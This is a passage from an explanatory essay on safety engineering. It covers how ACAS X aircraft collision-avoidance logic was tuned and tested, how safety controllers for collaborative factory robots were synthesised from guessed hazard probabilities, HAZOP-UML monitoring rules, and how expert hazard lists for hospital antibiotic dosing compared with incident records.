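The designers use the encounter model to test the advice and a separate model, called a Markov decision process, to produce it. This second model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalties incurred. For ACAS X, a state describes the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and there may be ten million states. The actions are the possible alerts, or no alert. A near collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one, with extra penalties for reversing an alert or demanding a faster climb.

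The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards, a procedure called dynamic programming. At each step it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty, counting everything that may follow. This takes about ten minutes and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X looks up the best action in this table once a second.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the penalties. Two aircraft are 20 seconds from a possible collision, and there will be one more chance to alert, 10 seconds before it. Without an alert now, there is a 20% chance that the aircraft will still be on a collision course at that point. Otherwise they will be clear. The penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 10 for an alert.

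Take the later decision first. If the aircraft are still converging at 10 seconds, an alert leaves a 4% chance of a near collision, and no alert leaves a 30% chance:

Alert at 10 seconds: 10 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 50

No alert: 0.30 × 1,000 = 300

The alert is clearly better, so reaching that state costs 50. Now go back to the decision at 20 seconds, when an alert would leave only a 0.2% chance of a near collision:

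Alert at once: 10 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 12

Wait: 0.20 × 50 = 10

The best advice is to wait. But suppose the designers cut the cost of an alert from 10 points to 5:

Alert at once: 5 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 7

Wait: 0.20 × (5 + 0.04 × 1,000) = 9

Now the best advice is to alert at once, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Waiting avoids four out of five alerts but raises the chance of a near collision from 0.2% to 0.8%. The two options tie when the penalty for an alert is 7.5 points, which means accepting 133 alerts to prevent one near collision. Radar recordings can't show how many alerts are worth accepting for that purpose.

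In the real calculation, it is also sometimes better to delay the alert when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, until it's clearer which one will end up higher, because an early guess may need reversing. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay. TCAS also assumes that pilots respond after exactly five seconds, whereas the ACAS X model assigns probabilities to a wide range of response times.

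### Nine rounds of tuning

With the first costs, ACAS X sometimes gave terrible advice. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. Holland and colleagues describe how the team revised the costs in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the team replayed the same encounters with TCAS and with ACAS X, listed and ranked the shortcomings, identified and changed the costs that caused them, and computed a new table.

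| Problem in early rounds | Change | After nine rounds, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer |
| More instructions to climb or descend than TCAS | Higher cost for every alert, plus a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer disruptive alerts |
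| 54% more alerts that sent an aircraft through the other's altitude | Costs tuned to allow these only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |

The nine rounds of ACAS X took fifteen months, while one TCAS revision took six years. This comparison overstates ACAS X's speed advantage, because the six years included validating a system for use on airliners, a stage ACAS X had not yet reached. Still, changing a number and recomputing a table is easier than rewriting rules that depend on each other.

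The modellers could not have found all these problems alone. A reversal that prevents a collision looks like a success in the statistics. During the development of TCAS, pilots had said that reversals confuse them and that they hesitate to climb towards an aircraft above them, so the team measured both. Specialists from several organisations also wrote down the old TCAS requirements and the reasons for them, and set the priorities for each round. Pilots flew the new logic in a simulator to check whether the alerts came at a workable moment, and the team reviewed hundreds of encounters one by one.

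Controllers' needs shaped ACAS X mainly through the requirement that it not disrupt existing procedures, such as aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart. Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2013) also describe a study in which pilots and controllers watched videos of horizontal alerts, which tell a pilot to turn, in the busy airspace around New York. The pilots generally found the alerts acceptable.

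Some of the people involved were both pilots and technical specialists. Jessica Holland, who led the tuning, is a commercially licensed pilot and flight instructor. Wesley Olson had been an Air Force pilot for 22 years and has a doctorate in engineering psychology. A team like this can more easily translate a pilot's complaint into a cost than one whose members have to explain their fields to each other.

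New costs alone could not fix the excess alerts on approaches to parallel runways. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts on these approaches than TCAS, an increase of over a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace the increase to the decision model, which did not represent such approaches. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS already alerted so often there that pilots frequently switched off its instructions. The designers added a second table, ACAS Xo, which the crew can select for the aircraft on the neighbouring approach while the normal table covers all other aircraft.

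The team found this fault because they tested against recorded alerts and models of particular procedures as well as the encounter model. Tests against the encounter model alone would have been unlikely to reveal it, because the model's builders had filtered out parallel operations, which they considered intentional.

### How much better than TCAS?

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues give these figures after the ninth round:

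| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Near collisions the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Published total | 3.60% | 1.48% |

The total number of near collisions is 59% lower with ACAS X. The system itself causes more than half of the remaining ones by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

The relative improvement is more trustworthy than the percentages. In the 2012 article, the risk ratio was 9.0% for TCAS, two and a half times the figure of a year later, and 4.8% for ACAS X. TCAS can hardly have improved that much in a year, so the simulated encounters or the assumptions about equipment and pilots must have been different. ACAS X had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS both times. It was also substantially safer in all nine rounds, so the result can't come only from tuning the costs against the same tests.

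Those simulations used a standard model of pilot responses, and real pilots are less reliable. Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded to alerts weakly or incorrectly. Morast is arguing for an additional cockpit traffic display and so has a reason to stress this figure. But if it is roughly right, both systems prevent fewer collisions in service than in simulation. ACAS X might keep more of its benefit, because its designers allowed for late responses.

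The reduction in alerts is harder to judge. Holland and colleagues give it as 59% in their summary and 50% in the text. They measured it mainly on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas. The monitoring programme had collected each encounter because TCAS gave an alert, so the recordings show which TCAS alerts ACAS X would avoid but not how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS stays silent. The true reduction is therefore probably smaller. The same selection weakens the finding that ACAS X created no new areas of frequent alerts around New York.

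### Old tracks and new aircraft

The radar tracks had another flaw as a basis for testing, because many of the aircraft already carried TCAS. If a pilot climbed in response to an alert, the track shows a climb and a wider miss, and the model treats both as ordinary flying. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from the radar data which pilots had been responding to TCAS. They expected the bias to be small, partly because American pilots followed the alerts relatively rarely. That reason weakens as pilots follow the alerts more often.

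European analysts had better data. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, used over 12 million flight hours from nine countries, recorded between 2015 and 2018. Where the radar data included a message that an aircraft had transmitted when TCAS gave an alert, an algorithm removed the pilot's response to the alert from the track.

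ACAS X will itself change the traffic. For years it will encounter aircraft that still carry TCAS. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) worked on logic for that mixture in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*.

Drones are a bigger change, because the American recordings contained few uncrewed aircraft, if any. According to the 2008 report, the model is suitable for drones that controllers treat like other aircraft and that respond in the same way. Many drones, however, climb slowly, circle over one place or fly where no controller is involved. The laboratory therefore built further models. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) covers chance meetings, such as those between a drone and a light aircraft, in which no controller has stepped in beforehand. An analyst can also specify the drone's flight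 path and draw only the other aircraft from the radar data.

The avoidance logic also changed. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists separate versions for large drones (ACAS Xu) and small ones (ACAS sXu). The designers of ACAS Xu optimised its tables for a wide range of aircraft performance. The system can also use radar, cameras and infrared sensors, because a drone has no pilot on board to spot aircraft without transponders.

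None of this supplies recordings of drones in close encounters. Dean and colleagues wanted such encounters for European tests, so they added three classes of drone, with piston, turboprop and jet engines. They gave each class its own limits on speed, climb and turning, and programmed typical flight patterns such as racetracks and figures of eight. With no real data yet, they had to assume that drones get into close encounters in much the same ways as piloted aircraft. The drone's behaviour in these encounters is based largely on its designers' expectations, while the piloted aircraft's is drawn from radar records.

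Operational experts regularly looked through samples from the model for encounters that no real aircraft would fly. The French firm Egis Avia helped correct the share of aircraft levelling off, and Lincoln Laboratory found too many extreme climbs and descents. Thales ran the drone encounters with ACAS Xu and suggested changes to the piston class. Even so, the version for piloted traffic had too few level-offs, which matters because level-offs cause many alerts. Expert review also can't establish how often drones will fly a particular path, even when experts can tell whether the path is plausible.

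Another assumption had to change for drones. Dean and colleagues had only 23,401 encounters for the version that tests vertical avoidance, and few of these were near collisions. They argued that when two aircraft pass within half a nautical mile of each other, it is only by chance that they don't pass within 500 feet, so they moved all such encounters into the 500-foot band. They dropped this step in the drone version because a drone may avoid a collision by turning, in which case the sideways distance matters.

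### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

RTCA, the American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, published a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020. TCAS is still widely used. Morast describes how it helped two airliners avoid a collision over Atlanta in the summer of 2026.

Accident investigators now push hardest for ACAS X. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has since recommended that all helicopters in class B airspace carry the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, once RTCA has finished the standard for it. NTSB staff also worried that a bill in Congress was too prescriptive and could harm the introduction of ACAS Xa. The Air Current called the FAA's replies on ACAS X noncommittal. By September 2026 the board had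 judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

The problem of old data comes up again with helicopters. The 2008 encounter model leaves out everything below 1,000 feet above the ground, where TCAS doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend, so it doesn't cover collisions like the one over the Potomac, which happened at about 300 feet.

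## Factory robots: hazard probabilities, controller design and the return to the hazard list

The ACAS X engineers could estimate probabilities from nine months of radar tracks, but a factory that installs a new robot usually has no comparable records. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) also used a Markov decision process to design the safety software for a robot welding cell, but they had to guess the model's probabilities.

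The machine is a collaborative robot, or cobot, which works close to people without a cage around it. An operator puts a part in a holder on a workbench. The robot arm carries the part to a spot welder, the two machines weld it, and the arm brings it back. The cell belongs to a British company that the researchers don't name, and the University of Sheffield built a replica of it.

A safety controller detects hazards during operation and moves the system to a safer state. The researchers wanted one that would use milder responses than a full stop where these are enough, and then resume work automatically. Stopping everything whenever someone comes near would also protect the operator, but frequent stops reduce output, and somebody has to restart the cell after an emergency stop.

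### From two sensors to a table of accidents

An earlier safety analysis of the company's cell had led to two sensors being added. A range finder with a rotating laser beam measures how close anyone is to the welder and slows or stops the machines accordingly. A light barrier stops them if someone reaches across the workbench while the robot or the welder is active.

Gleirscher and colleagues added a partial analysis of their own. It lists three accidents: the arm hits the operator hard, the arm touches the operator, or sparks from the welder burn the operator's skin. It also lists four situations that could lead to them, each with a response:

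| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shared workbench: operator and robot use it at the same time | For example, a monitored stop |
| Hand on the workbench: the robot is elsewhere | Limit the robot's force if it brings a part |
| Person in the cell: the robot or welder is active | Welder off, robot speed adapted to distance, signal to leave |
| Person at the welder: both machines are working | Welder off, monitored stop |

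The responses follow ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for cobots. In a monitored stop, the robot stays powered but does not move while a person is in the shared space. For each situation, the researchers also specified how work should resume once the operator has left.

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, an earlier version of the work, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) thank colleagues at Sheffield and the industrial partner for insights into robot control. Neither article describes a role for the cell's operators, who would probably know how often someone reaches past the light barrier to straighten a part, which is the kind of number the model needs.

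### How YAP turns hazards into states

*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes the software that connects such a table to a mathematical model. YAP treats each hazard as a "risk factor" that moves between phases. In the welder example, the factor is inactive while nobody is there and becomes active when someone approaches the running welder. The controller then switches the welder off and signals the person to leave. Once the person has gone, the factor counts as mitigated, and it returns to inactive when work resumes. If the response fails or comes too late, the factor may enter a fourth phase, the accident.

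Not counting accidents, seven factors with three phases each could combine in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways. The engineer reduces this number by declaring how the factors depend on each other. For example, nobody can be at the welder without first entering the cell. With 15 such constraints, the welding model has 122 combinations. Each constraint is a claim about how people move around the cell, and if the claim is false, the controller will be wrong in the situations it covers.

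The workflow has twelve steps. The engineer describes what the robot, the welder and the operator can do, then searches each activity for hazards, for instance with a HAZOP. The engineer then assigns a risk score to each action, a score to each change of activity or mode for how much it raises or lowers safety, and probabilities to human errors and sensor failures. In Gleirscher's example, switching from normal operation to a full stop improves safety by four points, and switching to a monitored stop improves it by three. Next, the engineer lists alternative responses to each hazard and scores them for disruption, effort and nuisance to the operator.

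For the welding cell, the inputs came from these people:

| Input | Supplied by |
|---|---|
| Layout and sensors | The company's cell and its earlier safety analysis |
| Accidents, causes and responses | The researchers, guided by the cobot specification |
| Model of the work | The researchers |
| Probabilities | The researchers' guesses |
| Scores for risk, disruption and nuisance | The researchers' estimates |
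| Choice of controller | Software, from the options the researchers defined |

Gleirscher and Calinescu's guidance on the method, in *Verification of deciding requirements*, calls for a technical description of the workplace, a hazard log and a list of safety requirements before modelling starts. It also calls for experience in probabilistic model checking (using software to explore every state of a model and calculate probabilities) and in reducing a real workplace to a small model. Gleirscher adds that the engineer needs substantial knowledge of the process model. Few people in a factory will have all this expertise, so a specialist in formal methods would have to work with someone who knows the cell. The specialist would also depend on that person for the hazard log, because the method starts from a finished list of hazards.

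### Three guessed probabilities

In the model of the welding cell, when the machines are running and the operator should stay out, the operator enters anyway 10% of the time. The range finder misses 5% of entries. If a person is at the active welder and the controller doesn't respond in time, an accident follows 20% of the time.

The researchers had no accident data for the application, and pandemic restrictions kept them from collecting any in the laboratory. They call their figures "best guesses". In the YAP paper, Gleirscher uses different ones for the same cell: 20% for the operator's error and 5% for the accident. The chance that an operator enters wrongly, the range finder misses it and an accident follows is then

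0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0010 with the first set

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005 with the second

Both sets only illustrate a method, so the difference between them doesn't matter in the articles. A factory manager would want to know which set was closer to the truth, and would learn more from the separate figures than from their product. If operators often walk in, the remedy may be a better layout or training. If they rarely walk in but are usually hurt when they do, a screen around the welder may help more.

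Gleirscher and colleagues defend the guesses by arguing that their results depend less on exact values than on which activities are more dangerous than others, and that people can judge this order more easily. This is reasonable for ranking controllers, but it works less well once a factory sets a limit on risk, as the mobile robot example below shows.

### What the computed controller achieves

To find a controller, the researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and EvoChecker. EvoChecker generates many candidate designs, evaluates each with a model checker, and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. The result is a set of designs, none of which can improve on one goal, such as productivity, without getting worse on another, such as risk.

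In one comparison, they varied the responses to the hazards and calculated productivity and risk in the model's own units:

| Shared workbench | Person in the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Limit force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

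Gleirscher and colleagues emphasise that the best controller is about 40% more productive than one that always stops. The design in the second row looks like a better trade-off, since it achieves about half of that gain with roughly an eighth of the added risk. But nobody can convert nine units of risk into injuries per year, so the company would have trouble deciding whether even that much risk is acceptable.

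The comparison also varied the response to a person at the welder, but this changed neither figure, probably because the controller had already reacted when the person entered the cell. A person next to an active welder is in one of the most dangerous places in the building. When a hazard like that has no effect on the results, an analyst should check whether the model represents it properly.

A separate calculation estimated the chance of getting from a hazardous state back to a safe one without an accident. On average, the controller raised this chance from 87% to 97%, but it made no difference in the worst state, where the chance stayed at 63%. The average gives every hazardous state the same weight, however rarely the cell is in it, so the remaining 3% is not an accident rate that a factory could compare with its records.

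### A second operator

The researchers then translated the controller into working code and tested it in a digital twin, a simulation that can exchange data with the real machines. Because the laboratory was closed, they ran the simulation without connecting it to the machines.

In all 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the workbench, walked into the cell and approached the welder. The software varied how long the operator waited at four points, so that each interruption came at a different stage of the robot's work. The controller detected and handled the hazards every time, and the work always resumed. With no failures in 100 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and it applies only to this sequence of movements.

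They then added a second person, so that one operator reached across the workbench while another walked up to the welder. The controller handled the hazard at the bench but did not respond to the one at the welder. The welder stayed on, and nobody received a signal to leave.

The cause is a rule in the model that "shared workbench" and "person at the welder" are mutually exclusive, which the researchers had declared because the two can't happen together with only one operator. YAP wrote this into the detection rule, so the controller recognises a person at the welder only if the range finder detects someone nearby *and* the shared-workbench hazard is inactive. When the first operator's hand is on the bench, that hazard is active and the controller ignores the range finder, so, as with the Mars Polar Lander, the problem can occur without any component failing.

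Formal verification could not have found this fault because the checker explores only the combinations that the model allows, and the model excluded the one that led to the accident. Gleirscher and colleagues count such exclusions as an advantage because they keep the calculation small.

They write that an extended risk assessment would normally catch the case of two operators, and that they left it out to keep the example simple. They are probably right that an ordinary hazard analysis would find it. If asked who else enters the cell, a supervisor might mention a trainee, a cleaner or a maintenance technician within a minute.

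### A mobile robot with assumed probabilities

Some of the same researchers next studied a robot arm on a wheeled base at Sheffield's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022, *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*). The robot collects a piece of metal, loads it into a cutting machine, retrieves the finished component and takes it to a tumbler that smooths it. An operator programs the cutting machine, supervises the work at the tumbler and steps in if the robot fails there.

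The team drew a diagram of the work activities, compared it with the floor plan and marked by hand where the robot and the operator might get in each other's way. They chose three of the robot's journeys and the task at the tumbler. They don't describe using guide words or any other systematic search for this step, so the list depends on what the person with the floor plan notices.

They also assumed the probability of each hazard, although they explain how a factory could measure it. Cameras or wearable sensors can track where people go, and software can then count how often someone is in the robot's way. One example they cite is the RECOLL project, which collected a considerable amount of data on a group of operators. Analysing the data helped to estimate how probable a hazard was and how it correlated with operators carrying out tasks incorrectly and with the system planning tasks incorrectly.

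That distinction is useful because clearer instructions might reduce the operator's mistakes, but only a change to the planning software will reduce the system's. Stefanakos and colleagues give no figures from RECOLL and did not use its measurements in their model. To do so, they would have needed a reason to think that operators at a tumbler in Sheffield behave like the operators observed in RECOLL.

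### How the probability changes the controller

When a hazard arises on a journey, the mobile robot can stop, take a detour or slow down. Stefanakos and colleagues scored the three responses for one of the journeys:

| Response | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

The controller is a set of probabilities with which the robot chooses each response. If a hazard occurs with probability p, and the robot then stops, detours or slows down in the proportions a, b and c, the expected scores per journey are

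Delay = p × (20a + 15b + 13c)

Risk = p × (b + 2c)

Suppose the factory accepts an expected risk of at most 0.12 per journey and wants as little delay as possible. If p is 0.1, the average risk score of the responses can be up to 0.12/0.1 = 1.2. The quickest option is to detour 80% of the time and slow down 20%, which gives a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and an average delay of 14.6. Mixing stopping and slowing down could give the same risk, but with a delay of 15.8.

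If p is 0.3, the average score can be at most 0.12/0.3 = 0.4. The best controller then stops 60% of the time and detours 40%, with an average delay of 18.

| Hazard probability | Best controller | Expected risk | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always slow down | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 80% detour, 20% slow down | 0.12 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 60% stop, 40% detour | 0.12 | 5.40 |

If the engineers assume 0.1 and the true figure is 0.3, the robot will detour and slow down when it should mostly stop, and the expected risk will be 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, three times the limit. The opposite mistake is much less serious. A controller designed for 0.3 has an expected risk of only 0.04 when the true probability is 0.1, though the delay is 23% longer than necessary.

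Stopping is always safer than a detour, and a detour is always safer than slowing down. Getting this order right therefore does not protect a factory that has set a limit. The factory needs the probability itself, or at least a cautious upper estimate.

It also requires everyone to define p the same way. Stefanakos and colleagues use p for the probability that a hazard does *not* occur when they explain their diagram, but for the probability that it does occur in their printed code. An engineer who took a value of 0.9 from the explanation and entered it in the code would design the robot for hazards on nine journeys in ten instead of one in ten.

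For the full process, the team used PRISM to try 456,976 combinations of response probabilities, varied in steps of 0.2. This took just under an hour on a laptop and produced a curve of the best trade-offs between delay and risk.

A controller that chooses at random makes a robot harder for the person beside it to predict, because the robot may usually detour but sometimes only slow down in the same situation. Gleirscher and colleagues note that operators need a robot's movements to be predictable. A fixed rule, such as stopping within a certain distance and detouring beyond it, might achieve a similar result on average while surprising the operator less.

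The digital twin of the mobile robot did use distance. In the one run that Stefanakos and colleagues describe, the operator joined the robot at the tumbler and came closer than the controller allowed. The controller ordered a stop, the robot complied within about a second, and work resumed after the operator moved away. But the log shows the operator arriving at 19:46:00 and the controller ordering the stop at 19:46:14. The delay had no consequences because the robot was idle in between, and it may come from how the simulation records events. In a factory, though, 14 seconds beside a moving robot is a long time, and somebody should find the cause before the controller runs on the real machine.

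### What a failed check can reveal

When a check fails, the analyst has to work out whether the hazard list, an assumption or the requirement is wrong. Going through them in a fixed order helps.

Gleirscher and colleagues first check whether the hazard can occur in the model. If no sequence of events in the model puts a person at the active welder, the model will show no accidents there, and the result is worthless. The usual cause is an error in the description of the work, or an assumption that rules out something operators really do.

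If an accident remains too likely, the analyst should look at the events that lead to it and check whether the controller had any response available. One version of the welding model included burns from sparks but not yet the shared workbench. For one of the computed controllers, the average chance of avoiding an accident from a hazardous state was 29%. When the researchers added the shared workbench and the responses to it, the figure rose to 100%. They had planned to add the hazards one at a time to see how the calculation grew, so the low figure was not how they found the missing hazard, but it shows how such a gap can appear in the results. The analyst gets this warning only if the model already contains the accident that the missing hazard leads to.

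*Could any controller meet the requirement?* With the guessed figures, the range finder misses 5% of entries, and 20% of unhandled hazards end in an accident. If missed entries lead to the welder at that rate, even a perfect controller leaves a risk of

0.05 × 0.20 = 1% per wrongful entry

Suppose the company demands a risk of at most 0.1%. No change to the software will achieve this, because the controller can't respond to someone it doesn't detect. The engineers could fit a range finder that misses at most 0.5% of entries. They could instead add a second range finder with the same 5% miss rate as the current one, which would bring the risk down to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.05% if the two fail independently. They could also put a screen around the welder. If none of these is affordable, whoever is responsible for the cell has to decide whether to accept a higher risk or keep people out.

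A checker can test whether the cell gets back to a safe state after the controller detects a person inside. The controller signals the person to leave and waits. If the model allows the person to stay, the checker will find a sequence in which the hazard never ends. The guidance by Gleirscher and Calinescu assumes "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour", but a person may have a sensible reason to stay, such as freeing a jammed part. An operator can tell the analyst which reasons for staying arise in practice. The designers may then need another response, such as a mode for clearing jams with the power off.

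If the simulation fails although verification succeeded, the analyst should try to reproduce the failed test in the model. If the model can't represent the situation, as with the second operator, the hazard list or the assumptions behind it need revising. If the model reproduces the situation but predicts a safe outcome, the fault is probably in the translation into code or in the timing.

A successful check can also mislead, because the software tests the formula as written, not what the engineer meant by it. Gleirscher and colleagues print one requirement with the inequality reversed, so that the probability of finishing the work without an accident must stay below a set bound. A controller that injured the operator every time would meet this requirement. They state a similar requirement correctly elsewhere, so this is probably a writing error, but the software would have accepted the formula.

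### What the researchers revised and what they only recommended

The researchers revised their model of the welding cell between 2020 and 2022. In the first version, when the operator and the controller were both about to act, the calculation could assume that the operator went first. This made some controllers look dangerous for no good reason. In the later version, the controller gets a turn after every physical action. The researchers also improved how the model represents accidents. These changes made the calculations more realistic but added no hazards.

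They also changed some of the requirements. In 2020, the robot had to make a monitored stop when it shared the workbench with the operator. In the preprint of the main article, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) ask only for "an appropriate mitigation", with the monitored stop as an example, which lets the software consider alternatives. The preprint still requires the robot to "avoid" active contact with the operator, while the published article requires it to "reduce the likelihood of" contact. They don't explain the change, but the new wording suits a cell whose range finder may miss one entry in twenty, since no controller could guarantee that the robot would avoid contact.

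The revisions that would require returning to the hazard list or the workplace remain recommendations. Gleirscher and colleagues say that the model needs changing if several operators use the cell, and that observations could replace the guessed probabilities so that the software could compute a better controller, but they did not do either. Stefanakos and colleagues planned to test their controller on the real robot later.

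If no design meets all the safety limits, EvoChecker relaxes the limits and returns a design anyway. Gleirscher and colleagues advise engineers to redefine the set of possible designs when this happens. An engineer who doesn't notice that the limits were relaxed could install a controller that breaks one of them. It would be safer if the software stopped and reported that it had found no design that met the limits.

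Other researchers have made revision a regular part of the method. Askarpour and colleagues, cited by Gleirscher and colleagues, model operators' mistakes so that designers can keep refining a controller until it handles them.

### Monitoring rules from HAZOP-UML

The way people use robots also creates hazards, and LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, developed a more systematic way to search for them. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applies the guide words of HAZOP to UML diagrams, which are standard in software engineering for showing what a system does and who interacts with it. LAAS used the method in projects with the robot makers KUKA and Robosoft and the aircraft maker Airbus.

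Guiochet's example is a robotic walking frame that helps frail patients to stand up, walk and sit down. The description of standing up has nine conditions. Four must be true beforehand, such as the robot being in front of the patient, two must be true afterwards, and three must hold throughout, such as the patient gripping both handles. The analyst combines each condition with six guide words, which gives 54 deviations. For example, combining "the robot is in front of the patient" with "no" gives the case where a patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place and could fall.

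The diagrams also help participants understand each other. Guiochet reports that doctors and mechanical engineers who didn't know UML could discuss the diagrams that show step by step how a person and a robot interact. Such experts can correct a condition before anyone builds a model on it. For example, before the robot helps a patient stand up, its battery must have enough charge to help the patient sit down again. A software engineer might easily have required only enough charge to finish the current task.

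The method would have given the analysts of the welding cell a good chance of finding the second operator. One of the six guide words is "as well as", which Guiochet interprets to mean that a condition is true and something unexpected is also true. Applying it to "the operator is at the workbench" prompts analysts to ask who else might be in the cell. However, Guiochet points out that no single technique finds every hazard.

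HAZOP-UML produces no probabilities. Guiochet thinks that the complex software in robots, and the people around them, limit what quantitative methods can do. The group in Toulouse therefore uses a different method to get from hazards to a controller. SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework) turns the results of a HAZOP-UML analysis into rules for a separate monitor that watches the robot.

The analyst first rewrites each hazard as a condition that must always hold, using quantities that the monitor can measure, such as speed and distance, and then lists the actions the monitor can take, such as applying the brakes. A model checker then searches for rules that keep the condition true and still let the robot do its job. The second requirement excludes rules that prevent the hazard by never letting the robot move.

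The rules don't depend on how often a hazard occurs, so nobody has to guess whether p is 0.1 or 0.3. But they rely on the monitor's sensors and brakes working as described, and an owner can't use the rules to estimate how much risk remains when the sensors or brakes fail.

Sometimes no suitable rule exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. It travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then loses 1 m/s of speed every second. To stop, it needs

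0.2 × 1 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.7 m

The monitor therefore has to brake when the person is 1.2 m away. If its sensor reaches only 1 m, no rule will keep the robot far enough away. The designers could fix this with a longer-range sensor or a speed limit of 0.8 m/s, at which the robot stops within 0.48 m.

If the robot's job is to hand parts to that person, neither change will help, because the condition rules out the job at any speed. The designers then have to go back to the hazard analysis and ask what harm the 0.5 m distance was meant to prevent. If it was a hard blow from the arm, they could replace the distance with a limit on speed and force near people, and run the search again.

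## Hospitals: what expert teams listed and what the incident records showed

Hospitals keep incident records of their staff's work, so experts' hazard lists can be checked against operations data, which isn't possible for a new factory robot. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, used such records to test two expert teams that had analysed how an English hospital trust gives two antibiotics. The process involved no robot, but the teams did the same job as people who list hazards for one.

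The antibiotics were intravenous vancomycin and gentamicin. Either can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong, so staff have to check the patient's kidney function, calculate a dose and then measure the drug level in the blood.

### The failure that neither team listed

The researchers invited 70 people and 14 took part, seven in each team. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), the thesis behind the article, lists the members. Team 1 had two microbiologists, two pharmacists, a nurse, a risk manager and a laboratory manager. Team 2 had a respiratory consultant, four pharmacists and two nurses. Each team met four times for 90 minutes, drew the process step by step, and listed 50 ways it could fail. A researcher ran the meetings but stayed out of the discussion.

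The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for reports from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 about the two drugs, of which 22 concerned the kind of treatment the teams had analysed. Thirteen of the 22 described failures that the teams had listed. The other nine described failures that were on neither list. Two were prescriptions with the wrong route for the drug, and seven were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

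Neither team listed the omitted dose itself, which is odd because both had listed several of its causes: the drug is out of stock, the patient has no cannula, or nobody tells the nurse about a new prescription. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "no" to "the nurse gives the dose" would have listed the omission almost at once.

The researchers also sent the results to the 56 people who had not taken part in the meetings. Only three replied, all of them consultants. One was satisfied and one questioned the scoring. The third had read Team 1's list and said it lacked several items, including a check for allergies. This consultant's main complaint was that staff often don't record when they gave the dose and when they took the blood, and nobody can interpret the result without both times. The consultant called this the most common failing. Team 2 had listed the missing sample time and given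 it the highest possible score for frequency. A second team can evidently fill some of the first team's gaps, though Team 2 did not fill the biggest one.

### Testing the records against the teams

The database also has gaps. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' notes. In another study, spontaneous reports identified 1% of prescribing errors.

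Both teams estimated that someone prescribes a wrong dose about once a week, or about 156 times in three years. The database holds two reports of such errors. Shebl acknowledges that staff under-report errors but still treats gaps like this as evidence against the teams' estimates. Yet if staff report 1% of prescribing errors, 156 errors would produce one or two reports, about as many as the database holds.

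The trust's own audits also support the teams. In 2006, an audit followed 19 patients on gentamicin for four weeks and found that only 10 had the correct first dose. The other nine amount to more than two wrong doses a week for one of the two drugs. Shebl decided against comparing the audits with the scores, because several of the listed failures could each lead to a wrong dose. The audits still show that two errors in three years is far too low.

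Under-reporting weakens the finding about omitted doses less. Seven reports are enough to prove that staff omit doses, even if many other cases went unreported. Omission may not be the most common failure, though, because a missed dose may be easier to notice than a miscalculated one.

Like Autosub3's fault log, the database also leaves out failures that haven't happened yet. Only about 15 of the failures on the teams' lists matched any report. Both teams listed giving the drug to the wrong patient, but none of the 22 reports described it, so an analyst working from the database alone would have missed it.

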